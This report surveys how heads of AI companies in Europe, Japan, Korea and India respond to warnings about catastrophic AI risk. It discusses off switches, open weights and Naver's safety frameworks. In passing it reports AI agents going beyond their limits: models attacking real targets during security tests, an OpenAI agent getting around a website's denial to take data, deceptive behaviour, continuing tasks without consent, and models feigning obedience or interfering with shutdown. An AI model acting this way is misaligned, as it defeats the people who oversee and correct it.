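For an off switch to work, the person who notices a problem must also control every copy of the model. Mistral planned to publish the weights of Large 4 on 26 October, and once people have downloaded them, Mistral can't switch off their copies. This may not matter for Large 4, but it would matter a great deal for an open-weight AGI. Mensch uses the off switch to reassure people about AGI.

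Finally, shutting a system down requires someone who is willing to do without it. In May, Mensch told a French parliamentary inquiry that letting Anthropic's model Mythos scan the army's code would create a dependency that was nearly impossible to reverse. If a country can't easily stop using a foreign code scanner, it may also struggle to disconnect the AI that runs its factories or its power grid. Mistral also supplies small models that make drones and other weapons more autonomous, and Mensch says that decisions about their use belong to the army. The decision to shut one down could then fall to an officer in the middle of a battle, with good reasons to keep it running.

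The off-switch argument works well for a chatbot in a data centre that its owner watches closely, but it is much weaker for the kind of system Mistral wants to supply, which many people have copies of and depend on.

#### Negligence

Mensch told France Inter that agents had gone beyond their instructions because of poor design and supervision, and that they had not shown an ability to act independently of their developers. The three Anthropic break-ins support his explanation fairly well. The models were doing security exercises that involved finding and exploiting planted weaknesses. An outside company had misconfigured a test environment, mistakenly leaving it connected to the internet, and the models continued the exercise against real targets.

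A case in Australia is harder for him to explain. An experimental OpenAI agent was doing the harmless job of collecting health statistics when a government website denied it some of the information. The agent got around the barrier and took the data. It obtained only aggregate figures, but nobody had asked it to break in. In later tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and sometimes continued a task without the user's consent. Better restrictions might have contained all of these systems, but the models themselves were trying to get past the restrictions, and more capable models will probably try harder.

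Mensch's contrast between bad engineering and independent action also matters less than he suggests. Careless engineering can cause a loss of control even if the AI has no will of its own. Hinton likens the agents' attack on Hugging Face to the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, a partial meltdown at an American nuclear plant, and expects an AI Chernobyl this year or next (Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*). By that he means something like a temporary failure of financial or energy systems, which is far short of extinction. Mistakes in design and supervision contributed to both nuclear accidents, and that explanation did not reassure people about reactors. If Mensch is right that some of the world's richest AI companies are negligent, that is a reason to worry more about what they build.

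#### Concentration of power

Mensch warns most strongly that two or three companies will export a technology that creates most of the world's economic growth, leaving Europe dependent on the United States. In his speech at the New Delhi summit, he called for open and decentralised AI and said that countries must control their own systems, according to Business Today's *AI Will Change How The Economy Is Run* (2026). An example of this dependence came in May, when European companies, including banks, had no access to the most powerful American models, such as Mythos, which is very good at finding security holes.

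Concentration is a serious risk, but that doesn't rule out loss of control as another. Altman named both in his post of 14 September. Dependence on a few companies is not in itself a catastrophic risk, so Mensch's statements about it don't count as warnings of catastrophe.

Open weights weaken an oligopoly, because customers no longer need its permission to use a good model, but they also make a dangerous model impossible to recall. Mensch has not accepted this trade-off. "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models," he said in 2024 in TIME's *Mistral AI's CEO on Microsoft and Europe’s AI Ecosystem*. Yet he told the French inquiry in 2026 that modern models, including Mistral's, can find the kind of vulnerabilities Mythos finds, and that such models can now orchestrate attacks. It is hard to see how releasing such a model to everyone could carry no risk, even if the benefits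 to defenders turn out to be larger.

### His claims about motive

On France Inter, Mensch attributed the warnings to the cost of building models. He argued that companies that have spent so much have an interest in limiting competition, and so in saying that AI is too dangerous for anyone else to deploy. That motive is plausible, since Amodei wants antitrust waivers so that rival laboratories can coordinate, and a large company can afford compulsory testing more easily than a small one. But a person can profit from a true warning, so the motive is weak evidence about the danger.

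The theory also fits poorly with warnings from people who have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely, and he says he doesn't trust Altman at all. He thinks Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg understand the risks but do too little about them because they would rather make money, which is nearly the opposite of Mensch's charge. In February 2026, 145 professors in Germany called for binding safety rules and an international agreement on red lines, according to *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, by the French safety centre CeSIA. CeSIA also notes that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all asked for some form of global oversight within a few days of one another. The professors' call is better evidence against the theory than the chief executives' requests, because the head of one of a few dominant companies might welcome global rules.

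Mensch has commercial interests of his own. Mistral announced in September that it was raising €3 billion, and he says it is months from catching up with the Americans. It sells a model that customers can run themselves and monitoring for their agents. It also competes with cheap Chinese models. The German search engine Ecosia replaced Mistral with Chinese models that halved its costs and improved overall performance, according to DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează*. At a summit in Berlin in November, Mensch urged Europe to find the capital and computing power to train its own most advanced models. Asking for that money would be awkward if he also warned that such models might kill people.

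However, a purely selfish Mensch might have welcomed a slowdown that bound only the leading American laboratories, because it would give Mistral time to catch up. It seems more likely that he believes most of what he says and that it also suits his company.

### Yann LeCun

Yann LeCun, a French winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs in Paris. He is its executive chairman, and Alex LeBrun is chief executive, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). He may not count as a company head if he leaves most of the management to LeBrun, but his view is still relevant because he answered Amodei directly in a lecture at Sciences Po, a Paris university, four days after the slowdown call.

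LeCun's argument is more technical than Mensch's. Large language models learn mainly to predict the next word, and he thinks they can't lead to human-like intelligence because they don't understand the physical world. He thinks today's models can't bring about the dangers Amodei describes, because only an AI more intelligent than people could. He accepts that such an AI will probably exist one day, but not within three years. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) reports that he also accused his opponents of partly wrapping themselves in ethics and of having an "enormous superiority complex", and described calls to restrict open models as a strategy for capturing the market.

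LeCun is dismissing the warnings rather than just deferring them, because he adds charges about motive to his three-year estimate. Ta Nea reports that he had earlier called claims of existential risk complete nonsense. His argument doesn't account for cyberattacks, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were language models and did not need to be more intelligent than people. A larger problem is that his own company, AMI Labs, wants to remove the limits he finds reassuring. It builds "world models", meant to predict what will happen in the real world and choose actions accordingly. LeCun told a conference in June that they might plan, reason and perhaps reach human-level intelligence. Alliancy remarks that these would seem to be the systems to worry about.

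### Other European company heads

On 18 September Reuters gathered reactions to the slowdown call from Black Forest Labs, Proton, Hugging Face and the German AI association. Mistral is more comparable to a Chinese laboratory than any of these four. Germany's Black Forest Labs is known for image generators and Switzerland's Proton for encrypted email. The association speaks for its member companies, so its position isn't the view of any one company head. Hugging Face has French founders but is an American company. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, backed embedded evaluators, which is neither a warning nor a dismissal.

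Britain is the most likely place to find exceptions, since British founders were among those who signed the 2023 extinction statement. Hassabis is the best known, but he is already counted with the Americans. Any founders who signed while running British-owned companies would be European exceptions for 2023. Their signatures would be weaker evidence of their views in 2026, given how much Altman's tone changed over the same years.

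Research for this report found no statements on catastrophe from the heads of five other prominent companies: Aleph Alpha and DeepL, German makers of language and translation software; the defence company Helsing; the London video company Synthesia; and SAP, Europe's largest software maker. They remain unclassified because establishing that they have been silent would require a much more thorough search of the German and British press.

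| Head | Company | Earlier record | Statement classed | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Mensch | Mistral | Deferral, 2023; dismissal, February and May 2026 | 8 October 2026: the idea that AI could destroy humanity "doesn't mean anything" | Dismissal |
| Yann LeCun (executive chairman) | AMI Labs | Dismissal | 16 September 2026: language models can't cause it, and the warnings serve other ends | Dismissal |
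| Alex LeBrun | AMI Labs | Not traced | None found | Unclassed |
| Chief executives | Aleph Alpha, DeepL, Helsing, Synthesia, SAP | Not traced | None found | Unclassed |

Neither of the two European leaders whose views are on record warns of catastrophe. That is a very small sample, and AMI Labs is a young company taking an unusual technical approach, so the European result depends heavily on Mensch. He is still the right person for the comparison, because he runs the only European company that does what the Chinese laboratories do.

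Political pressure probably doesn't explain Mensch's position. He has reasons to stay on good terms with the French state, since President Emmanuel Macron backs Mistral and defence work brings in 10% to 15% of its revenue. But France used its G7 presidency to announce that it wanted a global consensus on AI safety, so warning of catastrophe would have helped his government's diplomacy.

Mensch has been included in the debate over AI's risks. The French foreign policy institute Ifri announced a public dialogue between him and Hinton, *AI and Systemic Risks*, listed in its calendar for 8 June 2026. When EU leaders met in Dublin in November for their first summit on AI, he and Hinton were the only outside guests invited to the opening session. According to the invitation, Hinton's topic was the effects on society and security, and Mensch's was Europe's sovereignty and competitiveness.

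Mensch and LeCun show that the heads of companies that trail the frontier can choose not to warn of catastrophe even when no censor prevents them. They differ from the Chinese executives, though, in saying loudly and often that the danger is unreal. The five large Chinese companies that CNBC approached in September declined to comment.

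## Japan: Masayoshi Son and the heads of Japanese AI firms

Masayoshi Son has long believed that superintelligence is coming, but until October 2026 he talked about it almost entirely as good news. He founded SoftBank Group, a Tokyo company that invests in technology businesses, and still runs it as chairman and chief executive. Unlike LeCun, who is calm about today's AI partly because he thinks it can't become as intelligent as people, Son expects superintelligence soon. His record therefore shows whether someone with that belief will warn about it when no censor prevents him.

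### Belief without warnings

At SoftBank's shareholders' meeting in June 2024, Son predicted that within ten years AI would be 10,000 times smarter than any human genius. According to the Greek newspaper Kathimerini, citing CNBC, he expected AGI to come first, in three to five years. He defined AGI as AI one to ten times as smart as a person, and thought people could live with it much as they do now. He expected superintelligence, which he calls ASI, to change far more and to emerge from many models interacting like the neurons in a brain. Nobody knows how to measure "10,000 times smarter", but the number shows that he expects a very large gap between people and machines.

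Son told the shareholders that two years earlier he had wept because he was getting old and felt he had achieved nothing. Now he thought he was born to bring about ASI, and he said he was very serious. In Kathimerini's account, he promised a great improvement and mentioned no danger.

Hinton also expected AI to become much more intelligent than people, but he drew a darker conclusion. In a 2023 interview, he asked, "How do we survive that?" Fortune (2023) quoted him that October in an article about Son and AGI.

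By June 2026 Son thought superintelligence might arrive sooner. *Masayoshi Son Believes Superintelligence May Arrive Sooner* (Farhath, 2026) reports that he told CNBC that AI would build OpenAI's next model because human engineers would no longer be smart enough. That is recursive self-improvement, one of the two developments Amodei cited three months later as reasons to slow down.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has an entry from that month in its database of AI incidents and hazards titled *SoftBank CEO Predicts Superintelligent AI Within Two Years, Urges Governance* (2026). The entry is poor evidence that Son was already asking for controls. The OECD labels its explanation as AI-generated, and the headline of the Chinese article listed there attributes only the two-year forecast to Son. The headline also says that AI building AI makes governance urgent, but that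 view may well have come from a journalist, or the software that wrote the summary may have attributed it to Son.

Son was not cautious in his speeches that summer. On 24 June he told shareholders that calling AI a bubble was "blasphemy against AI" (The Standard, *Talk of a bubble is blasphemy against AI says SoftBanks Son*). The Next Web's *SoftBank’s Son says calling AI a bubble is ‘an insult’* (2026) adds that he asked them for another decade. On 14 July, at an event for business customers, he estimated that meeting the demand for AI would take $5 trillion a year. He said that people who condemn AI "are themselves spitting upward" (Ono, 2026, *‘Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward’*), a Japanese idiom in which the spit falls back on the person's own face. Newsday (2026) also quotes him as saying that people who refuse to evolve "are closing down their world".

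Son's attacks on bubble talk don't count as dismissals of catastrophic risk. "Those who condemn AI" could include people who fear catastrophe, but Son was answering people who feared losing money because AI might be worth less than investors had paid for it. People who fear catastrophe usually think AI will be extremely powerful, and many of them would agree with Son that it isn't a bubble. Judging by the available reports, he was quiet about catastrophic risk up to July 2026.

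### The Kyoto speech

On 4 October 2026, about three weeks after the slowdown call, Son spoke at an event alongside a science forum in Kyoto. The fullest account, NDTV's syndicated story *'Superintelligence Can Become Super Dangerous'*, describes his speech as "an uncharacteristic note of caution" and quotes only two remarks by him about risk.

One is about misuse. He said superintelligence can become "super dangerous" in the wrong hands. He didn't say what would happen, or to how many people. But he expects superintelligence to be vastly smarter than any human, so he probably meant something much worse than online fraud, and it seems fair to treat this as a fear of catastrophic misuse. This fear gives Son no reason to slow down, since he evidently trusts SoftBank with superintelligence. In *CEO Message*, a letter in SoftBank's annual report, Son (2026) writes that ASI "will far surpass human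 intelligence", under a heading about making the company the "No. 1 Platform Provider".

The other remark may be about the AI systems themselves. "We don't have any more luxury of having human fight against human," he said. NDTV's story then adds, in the reporter's words, that powerful AI models pose a far greater threat, which countries must join forces to control. If Son used words like those, he considered the models themselves a greater threat than war between people. The quoted sentence fits this reading, since people told to stop fighting each other usually have a common enemy. But the quotation is too short to rule out that he meant only that rivalry between countries makes it harder to keep superintelligence away from criminals and terrorists.

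In his quoted remarks, Son didn't mention extinction, mass death or an AI that people can't stop. He gave no probability of disaster, didn't mention Amodei's essay and didn't ask anyone to slow down. He wanted countries to trust each other and cooperate, but the story mentions no treaty, test or limit that he proposed. Business Today, citing Bloomberg, reports that he called on governments to regulate AI and set up safeguards. NDTV's longer text contains no such request, so the report is probably a loose paraphrase.

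The Kyoto statement is best classed as a warning about misuse and, at most, an acknowledgement of the risk of losing control of AI. It barely qualifies as a warning, because Son left the danger vague and called for action only in very general terms. A stricter reader could reasonably call the whole statement an acknowledgement. On either reading, Son said less than the four American laboratory heads, who all endorsed or wrote a text about losing control of AI.

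Son made his appeal for cooperation alongside Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, who had come to launch a 17-country declaration about using AI to speed up scientific research. China was not among the first countries to endorse it. NDTV's story doesn't make clear whether Son wanted to include China in the cooperation or was thinking mainly of the countries represented on the stage.

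Son was still promoting AI in the same speech. He said that AI would be ready to help robots interact with the physical world from 2027, and that AI and learning machines would account for at least 20% of the world economy by 2040, or about $46 trillion a year. ケータイ Watch's *ソフトバンクG孫会長「GDPの20％がAI関連に」、SoftBank Worldで15年後のAIビジョンを語る* (2026) shows that he had been making the 20% forecast since at least July. He also said in Kyoto, "This is just the beginning," almost exactly what he had told shareholders in June.

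### Why Son is an imperfect case

Son's worries about safety evidently did not slow his spending on AI. His largest bet is on an American laboratory, OpenAI. SoftBank has put $64.6 billion into it and owns about 13%. It finished paying a $30 billion instalment in October, the month of the Kyoto speech. The last $10 billion came from the largest sale on record of high-yield corporate bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is riskier, according to *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be* (Constantin, 2026).

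This makes him a poor comparison for the Chinese founders, whose companies build their own models. Son mostly funds models that others build, and most of what he knows about frontier AI may come from OpenAI, so it would be misleading to treat him as an independent Japanese voice.

His investment also gave him a reason not to alarm anyone. Business Standard's *Why SoftBank's Masayoshi Son regrets missing out on Anthropic investment* reports that OpenAI was seeking money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from a possible $1.4 trillion in September. That drop would cut the value of SoftBank's 13% stake by roughly $20 billion on paper. OpenAI had also postponed its stock market listing until at least 2027, partly because of safety concerns. Public fear of AI can therefore cost SoftBank a lot of money, so Son's quietness before October is weak evidence that he privately thought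 superintelligence was safe.

By the same reasoning, his warning in Kyoto deserves a little extra weight, because it went against his interest. But calling a product "super dangerous" in the wrong hands also implies that it is very powerful, which an investor in OpenAI wants people to believe.

### After Kyoto

Son doesn't seem to have repeated the warning in November. On the 10th, SoftBank announced that it had lost ¥768 billion over six months. Jiji Press' *ソフトバンクＧ、中間赤字に転落＝７６８０億円、データセンターで損失* quotes the finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, rather than Son. Concern about AI had spread after a surge in cyberattacks, and Goto said the time had come to look at AI in various ways, but that AI would be a big plus in the medium to long term. This is a mild remark about an ordinary risk, and Goto doesn't run the company. The Associated Press' *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's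 AI hopes falter* (Kageyama, 2026) doesn't quote Son either, but it mentions his very public friendship with Jensen Huang, the most outspoken American opponent of the warnings.

At an event held by the newspaper company Nikkei in Tokyo on 18 November, Son called Amodei "an incredible guy" and said he wished he had invested in Anthropic, according to Mint's *Masayoshi Son’s Anthropic regret*. He was talking about a missed investment, so the compliment shouldn't count as support for Amodei's views on safety. IT之家's *孙正义坦言未投资 Anthropic 是个“错误”，软银对此深感遗憾*, a Chinese account based on Nikkei Asia's report, adds that he again rejected talk of a bubble and said the real show was only now beginning. He wanted SoftBank's chips and data centres to serve Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

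Neither account includes a remark about catastrophe. Anthropic priced its shares for its stock market listing that day, so reporters may have ignored anything Son said about risk. Still, Altman and Amodei talked about the danger repeatedly throughout the autumn, and Son apparently did not.

### Other Japanese company heads

Junichi Miyakawa runs SoftBank Corp., the group's telecommunications company. In a speech on 14 July, he said that companies must modernise their systems and "safeguard society's foundations", according to SoftBank's *Rebuilding Systems for the AI Era* (2026). He was urging business customers to rebuild their computer systems around AI, not warning about catastrophe. One speech to customers is not enough to class him as silent on catastrophe, and as the head of another SoftBank company he would add little independent evidence.

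Sakana AI and Preferred Networks, two Tokyo companies that specialise in AI, would be better comparisons for the Chinese laboratories. The telecommunications company NTT, the internet company Rakuten and the computer makers Fujitsu and NEC also develop language models. The table leaves the heads of all six companies unclassified because its entries for them are not based on a search of the Japanese press for words such as 超知能 (superintelligence) and 制御不能 (out of control).

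In 2024, NTT and the Yomiuri newspaper made a joint proposal on generative AI and social order. The proposal alone wouldn't settle whether NTT's chief executive belongs among the leaders who talk about catastrophe, because it is the two companies' document rather than his own statement. It would count only if it warned of catastrophe and not just of harms such as disinformation.

| Date | Speaker | Company | Statement | Class |
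|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Masayoshi Son | SoftBank Group | AI 10,000 times smarter than any human genius within ten years | Quiet |
| June and July 2026 | Masayoshi Son | SoftBank Group | Superintelligence may come sooner; bubble talk is "blasphemy" | Quiet |
| 4 October 2026 | Masayoshi Son | SoftBank Group | Superintelligence in the wrong hands can be "super dangerous"; countries must cooperate | Warning about misuse (borderline); acknowledgement at most about loss of control |
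| 18 November 2026 | Masayoshi Son | SoftBank Group | Regrets not investing in Anthropic; AI is not a bubble | No reported statement on catastrophe |
| 14 July 2026 | Junichi Miyakawa | SoftBank Corp. | Companies must modernise their systems | Unclassed |
| No statement traced | Chief executives | Sakana AI, Preferred Networks, NTT, Rakuten, Fujitsu, NEC | None | Unclassed |

### What Son's record shows

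The table has a lot of evidence about Son but almost none about how common warnings are among Japanese company heads. His case is still enough to show that someone can believe in superintelligence for years without warning about it. For 27 months, from June 2024 to October 2026, he told the public to expect machines far smarter than people, and none of the reports from that time quotes him warning about them. He had no censor to fear and didn't think the technology was far away. So if a Chinese founder promises AGI and never mentions the danger, that alone is not a sign that someone has silenced him.

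It is less clear why Son changed his tone in 2026. His shorter forecast can't be the whole explanation, because he had already made it in June and was still mocking AI's critics in July. By October there had been more news of AI models breaking into computer systems, as well as the call for a slowdown. NDTV's story links his caution to the break-ins but doesn't quote him giving a reason. The break-ins can't have persuaded every company head, since Mensch knew about them too and blamed them on his competitors' negligence.

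## South Korea and India: heads of the leading AI firms

South Korean company heads mostly answered the call for a slowdown by saying their country is too far behind to slow down. Unlike Mensch's position, theirs doesn't depend on denying that the danger is real. The evidence for India is too thin to support any conclusion about company heads.

Korean companies are far behind by one rough measure, the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) in their models. Choi Byung-ho, an AI researcher at Korea University, said in Yonhap's *'AI 감속'에 복잡해진 한국 셈법* (2026) that the largest companies' models probably have more than 10 trillion parameters, while no Korean model has passed 1 trillion. He also thought that Korean models could not yet escape control and steal or destroy anything.

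### Responses to the slowdown call

Kim Sung-hoon, chief executive of Upstage, a start-up that trains its own language models, argued most clearly for putting off a slowdown. He spoke on 1 October 2026 at a Seoul seminar that the government's National AI Strategy Committee organised on the slowdown call. According to iNews24's *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"* (2026), he said that AI was moving beyond superintelligence to systems that evolve by themselves, and that slowing down would lock in Korea's gap with the global technology giants and make it depend on them even more. He said Korea should therefore acquire self-evolving AI first, and only then consider slowing down and adding safeguards in line with the global trend.

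Kim's self-evolving AI sounds like the recursive self-improvement that alarmed Amodei. So Kim would consider brakes only after Korea had built the kind of system that needs them. His argument against Korea slowing down alone is stronger, because that would hardly reduce the danger while American and Chinese companies carried on. The argument doesn't apply to a slowdown that everyone joins, which Kim left some room for.

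LG AI Research trains the conglomerate LG's EXAONE models. Its two heads responded at a company event in Seoul on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay. Lim Woo-hyung said that very fast development could bring abrupt social change, but that development had to continue. Lee Hong-lak knew of no evidence that the big American companies were really slowing down internally. If anything, he expected them to speed up their research, and he took their call to slow down to mean that companies should release models more carefully. *AI에 브레이크?…LG "가속했으면 했지, 감속은 없다"* (서, 2026) reports both men's remarks.

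Lee doubted that the Americans would do what they said, which is different from doubting the danger. Anthropic's six-week training delay, announced on 30 November, is some evidence against him, although that isn't long. Lim worried about social change, which is an ordinary risk. Both men count as quiet about catastrophe. They run a research institute inside a much larger group, so we can't infer from their remarks what LG's chairman thinks.

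Many others in Korean industry distinguished between developing models and releasing them. In ZDNet Korea's *AI 감속론에 복잡해진 한국 전략* (2026), people from companies and universities argued that Korea should keep developing AI while rivals such as China do, and put stronger safeguards on products and their use. Two days later, *"200㎞ 달려도 도로에선 100㎞"…한국 AI, 어디서 브레이크 걸까* (김, 2026) described similar views. Its headline refers to a car that can go 200 kilometres an hour but is driven at 100 on the road.

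This approach does not address the damage a model can do before its release. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face, so stricter rules for products would not have prevented the attack. Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies partly for this reason. If Choi Byung-ho is right about how limited today's Korean models are, safeguards at release may be enough for them, but would not be enough for the self-evolving AI that Kim wants.

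Lee Jung-soo came closest to supporting Amodei. He runs Flitto, which sells language data to AI developers, and he told iNews24 on 14 September that the checks on models had fallen far behind their progress. He said companies had concentrated on performance and put off work such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. If frontier companies slow down, he said, they should use the time to improve data quality, safety and verification. Flitto has a commercial interest in the first of these. iNews24's *美서 불붙인 'AI 감속론'* (2026) quotes him at length, but he doesn't mention mass death or AI that people can't stop, so his remarks are an acknowledgement at most.

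Other people at Korean companies spoke anonymously, so they can't be classed, but their comments show what worries the industry. One at a model developer told iNews24 that a slowdown among the leaders might let followers catch up, but that safety standards designed around the frontier laboratories might shut them out. Another told Yonhap that Korean companies already lag in capital, talent and computing power, and that permanent evaluation would turn this disadvantage into an official barrier to entry. Mensch made a similar complaint about competition but also accused his rivals of exaggerating the danger, whereas the Koreans' complaint would hold even if every American warning were sincere and correct.

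### SK and Samsung

Chey Tae-won chairs SK Group, whose subsidiary SK hynix makes memory chips for AI data centres. He often talks about AI and, like Huang, is labelled a chip maker. Three of his appearances between May and July 2026 fairly represent what he said before the slowdown call.

In a documentary that the broadcaster KBS showed on 28 May, Chey predicted that AI would first widen the gap between people who use it well and people who don't, and that AGI would later narrow it. Asia Today's *최태원 “AI 시대 인재 정의 바뀐다* (2026) reports his example of two people with abilities of 10 and 100. If AGI gives each of them another 1,000, they end up with 1,010 and 1,100, and the stronger one is only about 9% ahead. His example assumes that everyone gets the same AGI and that the AGI does what they ask. People who fear loss of control doubt the second assumption, which Chey evidently didn't discuss.

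He says Korea needs speed, scale and safety. In the documentary, he used "safety" to mean rules and institutions that let people use AI safely. At a forum in Seoul on 17 June, he warned about losing the race to build "intelligence factories", his term for facilities that produce AI output for sale. If it lost, Korea would become subordinate to others and have to use their factories, according to 경향신문's *최태원 대한상의 회장, “AI 시대에 한국에 필요한 세 가지는 속도, 규모, 안전”* (2026).

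A month later, at a business forum on Jeju island, Chey treated safety as a selling point. He argued that Korea can't beat the United States on quality or China on cost, so it should sell AI that is safer and more trustworthy than either country's, according to 경향신문's *최태원·권석준 AI대담* (2026). He also said that people were outsourcing their thinking to AI, and that companies adopting it should find new work for employees rather than cut jobs. 세계일보's *최태원 “SK하이닉스 주가, 시간 두면 우상향* (2026) reports that he compared current AI to a four-year-old child. He meant that a more mature AI would remember more and therefore need more memory chips, though someone worried about control might use the same comparison to ask what happens when the child grows up.

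Chey did not mention catastrophe in any of the three appearances. He named dependence, inequality and mental laziness as dangers, but none of these is catastrophic in the sense used here. We found no remarks by him after 12 September, so we don't know how he would answer Amodei.

His shareholders lost money over the slowdown call. *AI 속도조절론 '세기의 논쟁'… 엔비디아 "가속" MS "통제"* (민, 2026) reports that SK hynix shares fell 6.35% and Samsung Electronics shares fell 4.05% on 14 September because investors feared that slower model development would reduce demand for chips. Choi Byung-ho thought the investors were mistaken, since alignment research also needs a great deal of computing power. Whether or not they were, the chief executive of a Korean chip maker now has a good reason to avoid sounding supportive of a slowdown. The heads of Samsung and of Kakao, the internet company behind Korea's main messaging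 app, remain unclassified in the table below because they were not searched for by name.

### Naver's safety framework and its chief executive

Naver runs South Korea's best-known search engine and trains the HyperCLOVA X models. It is the best Korean case for testing whether an executive's silence about catastrophe means the company is unconcerned, because Naver has put its views on loss of control over AI in writing.

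NAVER announced its AI Safety Framework in June 2024 in a press release that named "severe disempowerment of the human species" as a potential risk. In a fuller description that August, NAVER (2024) used the same phrase to define loss of control, said this would go far beyond the effects of present-day automation, and added that it took the risk seriously. Few company heads outside the United States have said anything as stark.

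Naver dealt with the risk of loss of control by deciding how often to test its models. It divided AI into three levels: "hyper-scale" systems, which needed no regular test; "frontier" systems, the most capable now or in the next few years; and future systems, whose tests it would design later. It aimed to evaluate frontier systems every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Since performance usually improves with size, Naver suggested using the amount of computing as an indicator, so a model built with six times as much computing as the last one tested would need a test straight away.

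Computing power is a convenient indicator, but it doesn't capture improvements from better training methods. The description also doesn't specify which test results would indicate danger or how Naver would respond to them.

For misuse, such as using AI to develop biochemical weapons, the rules were more definite. Naver asked whether a system had a general or a special purpose, and whether its need for safeguards was low or high:

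| | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Release it and monitor it | Withhold it until further safety measures are in place |
| Special purpose | Give access only to authorised users | Do not release it |

Under the framework, at least on paper, staff from different teams would discuss risks, a working group would choose which ones to pass upwards, and the board or its risk committee would make the final decision.

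In a blog post on 19 August 2024, Naver described a slower way of losing control of AI. It wrote that as AI becomes extremely intelligent, people might hand it too much power or leave decisions to it altogether. This scenario does not require an AI to rebel or escape.

#### The 2026 version

In July 2026, Naver replaced this approach with a very different one, which it unveiled at the Seoul Forum on AI Safety, according to *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework* (Lee, 2026). NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) covers services such as its shopping agent rather than models alone. It sorts risks into nine categories by who might suffer (users, the public or the wider group of businesses around the service) and what they might lose (life and physical safety, money, or fair treatment). The terms "loss of control" and "disempowerment" do not appear in the text, which builds only on the misuse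 risks of 2024. The new framework also drops the quarterly tests.

Version 2.0 also drops the strictest rule from 2024, a flat prohibition on releasing the system. A service with high risk in a sensitive field now gets an impact assessment before launch and further evaluations afterwards. Naver still decides whether each service meets its safety standards, so it could presumably hold one back.

Naver still seems to care about safety. It opened a dedicated AI Safety Center in March 2026, and the board still makes the final decision. Naver says it made the change because its services now combine several models, some of them made by other companies, and because a new Korean AI law took effect in January. Neither reason implies that loss of control has become less likely. In August 2024 Naver was still calling HyperCLOVA X a frontier model, but perhaps it no longer expects to build a model that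 could escape control, and leaves that problem to the companies that do.

On the last page of version 2.0, Naver mentions agents that reason and act by themselves "within the scope delegated by users". People worry that agents will go outside that scope, as OpenAI's did. Naver promises only to examine whether it needs to define new risks.

#### What Choi Soo-yeon says

Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, talked about AI and society for about 45 minutes with two colleagues at a Tokyo technology conference on 27 April 2026. ZDNet Korea's *네이버, '스시테크 도쿄 2026' 참가* (2026) reports that she called AI social infrastructure and said Naver felt a heavy social responsibility. She promised innovation for users, growth for small businesses and digital sovereignty for countries. Sovereignty here means AI that suits a country's culture and values and that the country doesn't have to rent from abroad.

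On 31 October, seven weeks after the slowdown call, she appeared with Siemens' chief executive, Roland Busch, at a German business conference in Seoul. She said industrial AI will reach its tipping point when even small companies can use it easily, according to the headline of 유 (2026), *네이버 최수연 대표 “작은 기업까지 AI를 손쉽게 활용할 때, 산업AI의 티핑포인트 올 것”*. She has no reported remarks about catastrophe from either event. She counts as quiet on this evidence, but two business conferences are too few to establish that she has been silent on the subject.

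The cheerful speeches by Naver's chief executive date from 2026, and the company's 2026 framework mentions loss of control no more than she does. Her speeches contrast with the 2024 framework, but no public remarks of hers from 2024 are available to compare with it. The contrast therefore doesn't show that she is hiding a concern her company still expresses. Naver's example does show that a company can take human disempowerment seriously enough to write rules about it.

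### The Korean government's position

Korean executives who want to keep developing AI agree with their government. Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon, who used to run LG AI Research, has said that a country trying to catch up is in no position to talk about slowing down. In *AI속도 조절론과 한국의 선택*, the consultant Ha Min-hoe (2026) reports Bae's view and agrees that a follower need not stop because the leaders are discussing a slowdown. At the seminar where Kim spoke, Ha Jung-woo, the committee's standing vice-chair and a former head of AI research at Naver, called safe frontier AI a necessity for Korea.

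This makes Korea an imperfect example of free speech about AI risk, since an executive may want to please the government without fearing it. Still, Koreans can discuss the danger openly. The government committee held its seminar because American executives had warned about losing control. Ha Min-hoe's article describes experiments in which models pretended to obey or interfered with attempts to shut them down. Kim could have warned of catastrophe at the seminar and had an attentive audience.

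### India

It is not yet known whether the heads of India's leading AI companies are quiet about catastrophe. They are all unclassified in the table because their entries aren't based on a completed search of the Indian press. Some may well have warned of catastrophe. Most speak English in public, so a full search would be easier than in Korea or Japan.

Such a search should take into account how the companies differ. Sarvam AI and Krutrim, both from Bengaluru, train language models and are the closest Indian equivalents of the Chinese laboratories. Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys mostly sell computing services to other businesses, and their nearest Chinese equivalent in this comparison is Ray Von's OpenPie. Zoho sells business software and has also trained models for its own products. Reliance Industries is a conglomerate with a huge telecommunications business, and its head, Mukesh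 Ambani, is closer to Chey than to Kim.

Two of the most quotable Indians are not chief executives and would need to be labelled accordingly. Nandan Nilekani is chairman of Infosys. Sridhar Vembu stepped down as Zoho's chief executive in January 2025 to become its chief scientist, so he belongs in the same group as Tang Jie and Pachocki.

Speakers at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 could raise large questions, as Altman and Mensch both did when they talked about who should control AI. But an Indian executive who spoke there only about jobs or access might have been keeping to the host's theme. The weeks after 12 September are a better test, because Amodei had put the question of danger directly to the whole industry. No statement on catastrophe from any of these Indian heads has come to light from either period.

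It is equally unclear what they regard as the main risk. One could guess that TCS's leaders worry about jobs, Sarvam's about Indian languages and Reliance's about dependence on foreign models. But these guesses are based on what the companies sell, so it would be circular to use them as evidence that business interests determine what executives say.

### What the two countries add

| Date | Head | Company | Statement | Class |
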